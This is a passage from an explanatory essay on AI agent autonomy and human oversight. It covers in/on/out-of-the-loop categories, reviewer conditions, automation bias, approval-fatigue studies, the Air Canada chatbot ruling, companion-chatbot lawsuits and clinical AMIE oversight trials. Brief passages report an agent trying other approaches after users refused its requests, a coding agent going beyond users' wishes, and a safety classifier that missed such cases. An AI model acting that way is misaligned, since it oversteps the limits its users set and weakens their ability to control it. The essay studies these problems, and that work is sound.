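The total also probably does not measure autonomy. Run length is related to how little people take part, but permissions and reversibility are separate matters. Safin and Balta point out that the need for a person's approval depends on how the oversight is designed, whereas reversibility depends on the action itself. For example, a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

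Zheng and colleagues combine these features in their scale of allowed autonomy because they think actions become harder to reverse as autonomy increases. That may often be true of business software, though they acknowledge that reversibility varies greatly between applications. The overnight monitor is an exception because it is highly autonomous but leaves almost nothing to undo.

### When one scale is enough

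A single ordered scale is enough when a decision depends on only one thing, such as whether anyone could have stopped a particular refund. It also works for comparing two approval settings on the same agent if the tools and the job stay the same. Different systems can also share a scale if one scores at least as high as the other on everything that matters to the decision.

A profile is better for comparing different kinds of system or choosing safeguards. Safin and Balta argue that higher autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes, so designers should limit what the agent can do. They suggest, for example, holding changes back before they become final. The overnight agent could draft payments for its owner to send in the morning. It would still work alone all night, but its mistakes would be much easier to undo. A designer with only a combined score might miss this option,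 because the score wouldn't show whether the risk came from the long run or from the payments.

Profiles take more work to produce and are harder to explain to a busy manager. They also need updating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools or a new deployment can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. If the owner of the overnight monitor connects it to a bank account, its old scores for permissions and reversibility no longer apply.

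## Human in, on and out of the loop

Companies and governments often skip levels and profiles and simply promise to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase is one of a set of three:

- A human is in the loop if a person must act or approve before the system's decision takes effect.
- A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- A human is out of the loop if the system acts and no person is in a position to intervene in time.

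The coding agent has a programmer in the loop while approvals are on. With approvals off, the programmer is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop while away at lunch. The overnight agent's owner is out of the loop until morning.

### From control engineering to weapons

In control engineering, a loop is a cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. A driver who keeps a car in its lane by eye is part of such a loop. Under supervisory control, which Sheridan and Verplank studied for undersea robots, a computer runs the cycle with its own sensors. The person on the loop sets the computer's goals, monitors it and steps in when necessary.

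Military planners and their critics made these phrases popular. In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out. Human Rights Watch set out all three categories in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and attacks by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and attacks without any human input.

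Human Rights Watch also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because supervision was so limited that the operators were effectively out of the loop. This would be true of an operator who had only half a second to press a veto button. So even early on, the categories depended on what the operator could do in practice.

With AI agents, "loop" can also mean the agent's own cycle of model outputs and tool calls, which is how Osmond and Jego use it. An agent can repeat that cycle a hundred times with no person involved and still need someone's approval before its result takes effect.

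### Which loop, which person and what power

None of the three phrases specifies which decision the person takes part in. The table below shows how this could vary for an overnight agent that updates customer records.

| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | The owner approves each change to a record | The owner watches the changes and can cancel one | The owner reads about the changes the next day |
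| The night's task | The owner approves the finished batch before it replaces the old records | The owner gets progress reports and can halt the batch | The new records go live before anyone wakes up |
| The whole deployment | The agent stops working each month unless a manager renews it | A manager reviews its results and can switch it off | Nobody reviews it after installation |

The same agent could be in a different column in each row. If it changes a copy of the records overnight and the owner approves the copy in the morning, the owner is out of the loop for every tool call but in the loop for the task. A company could truthfully advertise this as having a "human in the loop", although a customer might imagine closer oversight.

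The phrase also doesn't specify which person it refers to. The service voice agent always has a customer on the line, but the customer can't stop it from paying somebody else's refund. A supervisor might be able to stop it, while an outside auditor might see only a sample of refunds months later.

Software can hide whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a human-input setting with three values. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until someone tells it to end, and one set to "never" doesn't ask. Each agent has its own setting, so a person can chat with one agent while many others work out of sight.

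Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored ten applications built with AutoGen by reading their code. In two of them, Dream Team and a program based on GraphRAG, one sub-agent involves a person but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Yet the three raters put Dream Team in the most autonomous group for human involvement and the GraphRAG program in the least. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

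The person's power also varies. They might be able to edit a plan, refuse a single action, shut down the whole system, or only complain afterwards. Someone who can only shut the system down may hesitate to do so over a small mistake, because that would also stop the work that is going well.

All three gaps appeared in November 2026, when US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from one interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

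These would be very different rules. If a general approves an operation in the morning and AI systems choose 200 targets during the day, the general's approval satisfies the third version, but the first seems to require a person for every target. None of the versions defines "involved", so a junior officer who receives a list of the targets might be enough even under the first.

The Chinese account is broader still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The definition of an autonomous weapon could matter a lot. Breaking Defense reported that China has tended to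 count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight at all and nobody can shut it off. Under that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets would not be autonomous as long as it had an off switch.

Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had been more specific. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House as saying that both leaders affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That statement identifies the decision, but not who must make it or how much they may rely on an AI system's warning that an attack is under way.

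### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Suppose the company that runs the service voice agent requires a supervisor to approve every refund above £50. The supervisor sees the customer's claim, the order history and the agent's reasons, and has ten minutes for each case. They know the refund rules and can refuse any payment. A manager checks some of their decisions and cares about both wrongly approved and wrongly refused refunds. This arrangement is sound, but it would fail if the company removed any one of five things: the supervisor's information, time, knowledge of the rules or power to refuse, or the manager's checks.

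The first is information, because a supervisor who sees only "Refund £80?" and two buttons can refuse but has no basis for doing so. Many requests from coding agents have this problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than a preview of an edit or a summary of a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code is in the file. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved uninformative requests like this.

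Human oversight also depends on time. If 400 refund claims arrive during an eight-hour shift, a supervisor has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to read the claim but probably not to check it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A person on the loop needs time to notice a problem and react to it, and in a live conversation they may have only a second or two.

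Suppose a temporary worker who has never read the refund rules fills in for the supervisor. The worker could study every case for ten minutes and still approve claims that the rules exclude. More information wouldn't help much, because the worker couldn't tell which parts mattered. The advice chatbot's user is often in the same position.

A competent supervisor who lacks the authority to stop a refund can only add a note to the file. Authority can also be weaker than it looks, because someone who can refuse each action may still be unable to prevent the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

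Finally, the supervisor needs a reason to use that authority. If the company pays them per case closed and demands a written explanation for every refusal, approving everything is the sensible choice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested something similar in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). People made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

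These conditions apply to a particular person and a particular decision, so an organisation can check them one by one. It could time the reviews, look at what the screen shows, and find out what happened to the last employee who refused a payment. These checks are more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop. Even if all five conditions hold, the person still has to pay attention.

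### How often people catch mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Adding a person who does almost nothing is enough to satisfy the first kind. Under the third kind, the official must understand the algorithm's output, be able to override it and avoid relying on it too much. Later laws, including the EU's AI Act (Article 14), also call for this kind of oversight.

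According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human reviewer reassures people. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

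Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some also followed the computer's wrong instructions even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, showed otherwise. Having the computer apparently made students less likely to look at the information they needed, even though it was in front of them.

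People who approve an agent's actions see a stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so approval rates don't show how well people review requests. A better test is to insert a dangerous request and check whether reviewers notice it.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

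The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught just six of those. Using both would therefore have raised the proportion caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least in this test, supplementing an automatic check with a person who clicks through requests would have made almost no difference.

One weakness of the study is that Anthropic was testing its own product. Another is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. But that can't easily explain why they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests, since the files mattered no more to them at the start than at the end. Fatigue or habit is a more likely explanation.

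Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

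Many users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports similar habits among 16 study participants. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

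*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating users' approval clicks as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit or to get on with their work. If a company gave an agent more freedom because users rarely refused its requests, it could be acting on fatigue that the agent itself had caused.

### Where human review has helped

Some reviewers do much better. Green discusses Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. A computer gives each case a risk score, and the staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the computer's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

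A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm's decisions would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the proportions of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, which the staff reduced to 9. The staff were clearly doing more than approving the algorithm's choices, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better.

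Their situation met most of the conditions that the coding testers' situation did not. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had information besides the score. They also knew the work well, and a bad decision could leave a child in danger.

Programmers also know what they meant to ask for, which an automatic reviewer does not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond the user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who had asked the agent to "clean up" some work would know that they hadn't meant it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes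 themselves, which is consistent with its test results if they have only a few such changes to review.

Designers can make those reviews easier by asking fewer and better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes two ways to do this. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, which cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. The other is to ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, though they may be objecting to a plan's style rather than to any danger in it. Once they approve a plan, users are also out of the loop for the individual steps unless they keep watching and interrupt when something looks wrong, as many experienced users do.

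*Options, Not Clicks* tests another approach, a permission system called ConLeash. When a user chooses "Always Allow", ConLeash limits the permission to a boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. In the ordinary system used for comparison, the same click allowed every use of the tool. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary system. These limits reduce the damage when people click just to dismiss a request.

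### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent mistakes may still have to answer for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can similarly bear the moral and legal responsibility for it, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

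The supervisor with 400 refunds to approve is at risk of this. If the voice agent pays a fraudster £5,000, the company's log will record that the supervisor approved the payment at 3.42 pm, but probably not that they had 72 seconds to decide. The company can truthfully say that a human made the final decision, and it may retrain or dismiss the supervisor without changing the agent or the workload. Green similarly argues that requirements for human oversight let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

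Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. The driver had a duty to watch the road, and Uber had designed a job in which some drivers would predictably stop watching.

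Skitka and colleagues' experiment suggests that people check a machine more carefully when they are accountable for the outcome, so relieving reviewers of all responsibility would remove one of their reasons to refuse. But holding the refund supervisor accountable doesn't give them more time or put the missing information on the screen. Before the company holds the supervisor responsible for a bad payment, it should be able to show that a careful person in the same position could have caught it.

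## Whether the loop categories hold in live conversation

The refund supervisor reviews written claims, which can wait for review. In a conversation, the customer hears or reads the system's output almost immediately. This might seem to make oversight unnecessary, because a chatbot can't continue without a person taking part.

### The argument that the user is the overseer

A person using an advice chatbot writes every prompt, reads every reply and decides what to do about it. The chatbot has no tools, so nothing happens in the world until the user acts. On this view, every such chatbot already has a human in the loop, and no company needs to add one.

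This is right for some users. A programmer who asks the advice chatbot for a short function can read the code, run it on a few examples and throw it away if it fails. The programmer meets the same five conditions that the refund supervisor needed: they have the information, time and knowledge to check the reply, nobody can make them use it, and they will have to deal with the bugs if they use it carelessly.

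Other users are in a much weaker position, and the first premise already overstates their control, because the system often directs the conversation even when the user writes every prompt. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. It moves through five phases and chooses each question based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. The patient writes all the prompts, but most of them are answers to AMIE's questions. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, may also lead the conversation. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that one group of US bills defines them partly by the unprompted questions they ask.

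Users can also read every reply without checking it. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients can't always tell good medical advice from bad. The user is usually the person the advice affects, which gives them a reason to care about mistakes but may also leave them too worried or too hopeful to judge the reply well. Some users are children or people in a crisis.

The last premise, that nothing happens until the user acts, fails when the words themselves do the harm. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a simulated consultation in which the patient asked a version of AMIE whether the problem could be something serious, like cancer. AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities. A "yes" would have frightened the patient before they had decided anything. A mistaken "no" could have been worse, because a reassured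 patient may do nothing and never see a doctor. Similarly, a voice agent that reads out another customer's address has disclosed it as soon as it speaks.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case tested whether customers should check what a chatbot tells them. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but didn't get a refund despite months of emails.

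By the argument above, Moffatt was the human in the loop. They wrote the question, read the answer and decided to buy, and the correct rule was one click away. Air Canada made a similar point in its defence, but tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

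Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling is narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada cited contractual terms in its defence but didn't supply them, and a company that did might do better. Still, the ruling makes it risky for a company to count its customers as the people who catch its chatbot's mistakes.

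An employee also had a chance to catch this error. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt phoned Air Canada to ask how large the discount would be, and a representative said each flight would cost about $380. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for the discount after the trip. The representative could probably have corrected the chatbot's answer but may not have known what it was. A person took part in the sale, but nobody at the airline reviewed the answer that caused the dispute.

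### Influence over many turns

A reviewer could have spotted Air Canada's mistake by reading one reply. Other harms may not be visible in any single reply. Suppose a lonely user talks every evening to a companion chatbot that is always sympathetic and available. After six months, the user has stopped seeing friends. A reviewer who saw any one reply would probably approve it. The user has read every reply, but to notice the problem they would have to detect a gradual change in their own judgement.

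Several families have sued over alleged harms to children who used companion chatbots. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) follows the cases through their court records. In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit alleging that the companion chatbot app Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, and its founders, as well as Google and Google's parent company.

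In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of them. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools.

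The court never decided whether the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case on 15 October 2026 and can't bring it again. The settlement terms aren't in the court record. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and it agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

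The lawsuit therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot can cause such a death. It does show that anyone who counts the user as the overseer must also count a 14-year-old alone with a companion chatbot as human oversight. The alleged defects matter here too, because an age check could show a company that its user is a child, and a reporting tool gives people a way to alert someone outside the conversation.

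### The time available in speech

If the user can't always be the overseer, a company could add one, but speech leaves very little time for it. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all ten avoid both talking over each other and leaving silences. After a yes-or-no question, the average gap before the response was 208 milliseconds. The averages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds.

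People read meaning into longer gaps. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome responses, such as refusals. In one phone call they quote, the caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

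Speech models can roughly keep up with this pace. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds, which is between the Japanese and Danish averages.

A human reviewer can't keep up with a live call. Suppose a supervisor must approve each of the service voice agent's replies before the customer hears it, and each review takes ten seconds. That is almost fifty times the average gap between turns in human conversation. Over a call with thirty replies, the reviews add five minutes of silence. If each exchange would otherwise take ten seconds, the call becomes twice as long. The supervisor also can't do much else during the call, so the company might as well have them speak to the customer directly.

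Letting the supervisor listen and interrupt only partly helps. *Human turn-taking development* puts the usual length of a turn at about two seconds. If the agent wrongly tells the customer "Yes, you'll get the full amount back", the supervisor hears the mistake at the same moment as the customer. The supervisor can correct the agent straight afterwards, which is enough for many mistakes but not for the disclosed address.

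Software can check replies faster than a person can. In the version of AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues tested, a second program screened every reply for medical advice before the patient saw it, and rewrote the reply if necessary. Even in typed chat, they limited the program to three attempts per reply so that patients wouldn't wait too long. Such a check doesn't put a person in the loop, though it may well be worth having.

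In a live conversation, actions are easier to delay for approval than words. The voice agent can keep talking while a refund waits for the supervisor's approval, and callers are used to hearing that someone needs to check with a colleague. A person can therefore be in the loop for the refund but not for the agent's promise of it. After Moffatt, a company would be unwise to assume that the promise doesn't matter.

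### Ways to put an overseer into a conversation

One option is to keep a human speaker and let the AI suggest what to say. A member of staff sees each suggestion on a screen and chooses whether to use it, so a person is in the loop for every reply. The pace of speech is a problem here too. Levinson and Torreira point out that people need more than 600 milliseconds to prepare even a word, so they must usually start planning a response before the other speaker has finished. A suggestion that appears when the customer stops talking is therefore already late. The member of staff can leave an awkward pause, ignore the suggestion or read it out without much thought. If they read out suggestions this way all day, the software is choosing the words even though a person says them.

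Another option is for the AI to conduct the conversation and hand it to a person when necessary. Agents from Hippocratic AI, a healthcare company, phone patients about low-risk matters such as taking their medicine, and can pass them to a nurse. A separate model monitors the dialogue for safety concerns. In India, a WhatsApp chatbot called ASHABot answers questions from community health workers and sends the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. These arrangements have the same weakness as level 3 driving, because the system has to detect that it needs help and somebody has to be ready to give it. Until the handover, there may be nobody overseeing the conversation.

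People can also check replies soon after the system sends them. Doctors who supervise Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the chat. For Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, staff monitored all the replies and contacted patients if a reply was inappropriate or a safety concern came up. Checking after sending probably works well if the chatbot gives a wrong dose that the patient plans to take at bedtime, but less well if the patient acts on the reply straight away.

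Brodeur and colleagues used the most intensive arrangement, in which a physician watched every chat live. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took their history and told them about possible diagnoses. The physician, whom the patient could not see, followed on a shared screen and had to stop the chat if someone seemed at immediate risk of harm, AMIE seriously upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

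No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians spoke to the patient on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE after it had described a past operation as upcoming. A reviewer counting only the stops would have missed these smaller contributions.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but by the standard calculation it is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The patients were also selected, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints. Even so, two more patients who started a chat turned out to want to discuss one of the excluded subjects rather than the complaint on their record. So a conversation can leave its intended domain within a few messages, even after careful screening.

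The Boston physicians were meaningfully on the loop, since they understood the subject, could see everything and had the power to stop the chat. But the arrangement needs one physician for every conversation, so it suits a trial better than daily use. The physicians also said the chats mostly ran by themselves and left them to observe. Bainbridge warned that people's attention tends to drift in this sort of job, although 100 chats shared among seven physicians may have been too few for that to happen.

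The same study shows how a later check can fail for logistical reasons. Clinicians were supposed to get the transcript and a summary before each appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to look at either. Research staff had to store the files securely and email them, which took time. Since clinicians returned surveys for only 61% of the visits, the true proportion could be higher or lower.

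An audit done weeks later can't change the conversations it covers, but it may be the best way to find gradual influence. The auditor has to read a user's whole history to find it. A random sample of single replies would be easier to grade but would probably miss gradual influence on a lonely user. Reading whole histories intrudes much more on people's privacy, though, and users of a companion chatbot may object strongly.

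### Approval before the advice

Vedadi and colleagues tried to avoid the timing problem by separating the interview from the advice. Their system, g-AMIE, asks the patient questions but isn't supposed to give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. When it has enough information, it ends the chat, writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with its proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician later reads the note, the draft and the full transcript, makes edits as needed, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no individual advice before this review.

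In the g-AMIE study, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor played the same case three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had recently started practising, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted each interview, and a separate group of physicians graded everything.

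| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages the overseeing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

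Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a complete text consultation took in an earlier study. The overseeing physicians still seem to have checked the cases before approving them. Across all three groups, they thought about 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit. They removed invented details and often added tests or a more urgent level of care.

Yet their edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. The graders found the list of possible diagnoses better after editing in only 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. They also judged the overseeing physician's decision right in only half the cases, and poor editing was their most common complaint. Human review can therefore make some of the results worse even when it meets all the usual conditions, as it did here. The physicians had the information, knowledge and authority they needed, and were told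 to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

The physician may still be useful. Comparing average quality before and after editing may hide a few cases in which the physician prevented something serious, and 60 simulated cases are too few to measure rare disasters. The physicians also complained that they couldn't contact the patient flexibly, as they normally would when in doubt. The comparison with human interviewers is even weaker, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding advice, and these clinicians had no training in it.

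The boundary between interview and advice is also blurry. A single grader judged whether each interview contained advice. The 10% of g-AMIE interviews that failed were borderline, since none was rated as "definitely" containing advice. In an earlier exercise, three raters labelled 1,309 turns of dialogue for medical advice and agreed 80% of the time. If experts disagree this often, an automatic filter can't enforce the boundary perfectly.

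With delayed approval, a person is in the loop for the diagnosis and the plan but not for the interview. This is a good compromise for many purposes. The service voice agent, for example, could take the details of a disputed refund and promise a decision by email the next day. But delayed approval works only if the matter can wait, so it needs a separate route for urgent cases, such as a patient who mentions chest pain halfway through the interview.

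### Stages for AI in psychotherapy

Delayed approval is harder to use in psychotherapy because the conversation is much of the treatment. A therapist could approve a written exercise before the patient gets it, but couldn't hold every sympathetic question overnight for approval.

Psychologists led by Elizabeth Stade proposed in 2024 that AI could enter psychotherapy in three stages. At the assistive stage, the AI does limited jobs such as drafting notes for the therapist. At the collaborative stage, it takes on parts of the treatment, such as giving feedback on a patient's exercises, and the therapist reviews its work. At the fully autonomous stage, it assesses and treats patients without a therapist's direct oversight.

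In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) give medical agents a very similar scale, based partly on the autonomy levels used for driving and for surgical robots. At their first level, a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, the agent plans its own work and uses tools, but a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At the third, the agent runs the whole process and calls a person only for exceptions.

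The assistive stage is clear enough, since the therapist conducts the conversation and the patient may never deal with the AI. The collaborative stage covers arrangements that differ greatly in what the therapist can prevent. One therapist might edit the AI's feedback before the patient reads it, while another might read at 9 am a chat that the patient had with the AI at 2 am. Both review the AI's work, but only the first can stop a harmful sentence from reaching the patient. Zhu and colleagues' second level requires review before action, so it would exclude the 2 am chat and probably Therabot too.

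The autonomous stage has a different problem, because it covers both systems designed to work alone and chatbots that people use in place of a therapist. A company might design a therapy system to work alone, test it for years and arrange for a crisis team to answer its alerts. Someone who can't afford a therapist might confide in the advice chatbot every night. No therapist oversees the conversation in either case. Zhu and colleagues, who mostly study medical imaging, say no current system fully reaches their third level, which expects the agent to call a person when something unusual happens. The advice chatbot falls short of that level because it can't call anyone, yet it operates with less oversight than the level allows.

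A chatbot's developer may never have assigned it any role in therapy, so a scale for assigned autonomy doesn't cover it. Lawmakers have met the same difficulty. Gluck and Fryc describe some bills that use a test of whether a system is meant for therapy, and others that add a test of whether users would reasonably believe they were getting it.

The three stages are still useful for planning. A clinic could reasonably start with notes, move on to feedback that a therapist approves, and wait for much better evidence before allowing independent treatment. To protect patients at the second stage, the clinic would have to decide what the therapist reads and when.

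### Stating the overseer, the unit and the delay

"Human in the loop" still has a clear meaning in conversation when the system can hold back an action or statement, such as a refund or a diagnosis, until a person approves it. It also applies when a human speaker chooses between suggestions. It doesn't apply to a voice agent's spoken replies, because nobody can approve a reply in a fifth of a second. "On the loop" describes someone who follows a whole conversation and can stop it or take over, though that person can seldom stop a single reply. "Out of the loop" is accurate for most spoken replies.

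A fuller description would include who the overseer is, what unit they review, and the time between the system producing that unit and the overseer reviewing it. The table describes the main arrangements in these terms.

| Arrangement | Overseer | Unit reviewed | When the review happens | What the overseer can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to a speaker | The member of staff who is talking | Each reply | Before anyone hears it | Any reply, if they have time to think |
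| Live watching, as in Boston | A physician | The whole chat | As it happens | The rest of the chat |
| Rating replies, as with Mo | A doctor | Each reply | Up to 15 minutes later | Later replies, and some actions based on earlier ones |
| Handover after an alert | A nurse or other staff | The conversation from then on | When somebody answers | Later harm only |
| Delayed approval, as with g-AMIE | A physician | The diagnosis and plan | Before the patient gets them | Bad advice, but not a bad interview |
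| Later audit | An auditor | A sample of chats, or one user's history | Days or weeks later | Repetition |

The overseer column doesn't include the customer or patient. They take part in every one of these conversations, which is useful to record, but taking part is different from overseeing. A company could still name its users as overseers if it showed that they can recognise mistakes and do catch them, as the programmer with the short function probably would.

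For the service voice agent, a company might write that a supervisor approves every refund above £50 before payment and that nobody reviews spoken replies before customers hear them. It could add that staff take over within 30 seconds if a caller asks for a person, but only between 8 am and 8 pm, and that an auditor listens to 50 complete calls a week. An inspector could test most of this with a few phone calls, including one at 9 pm. For the advice chatbot, the entry for the overseer may be "none".

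## Measuring autonomy before release

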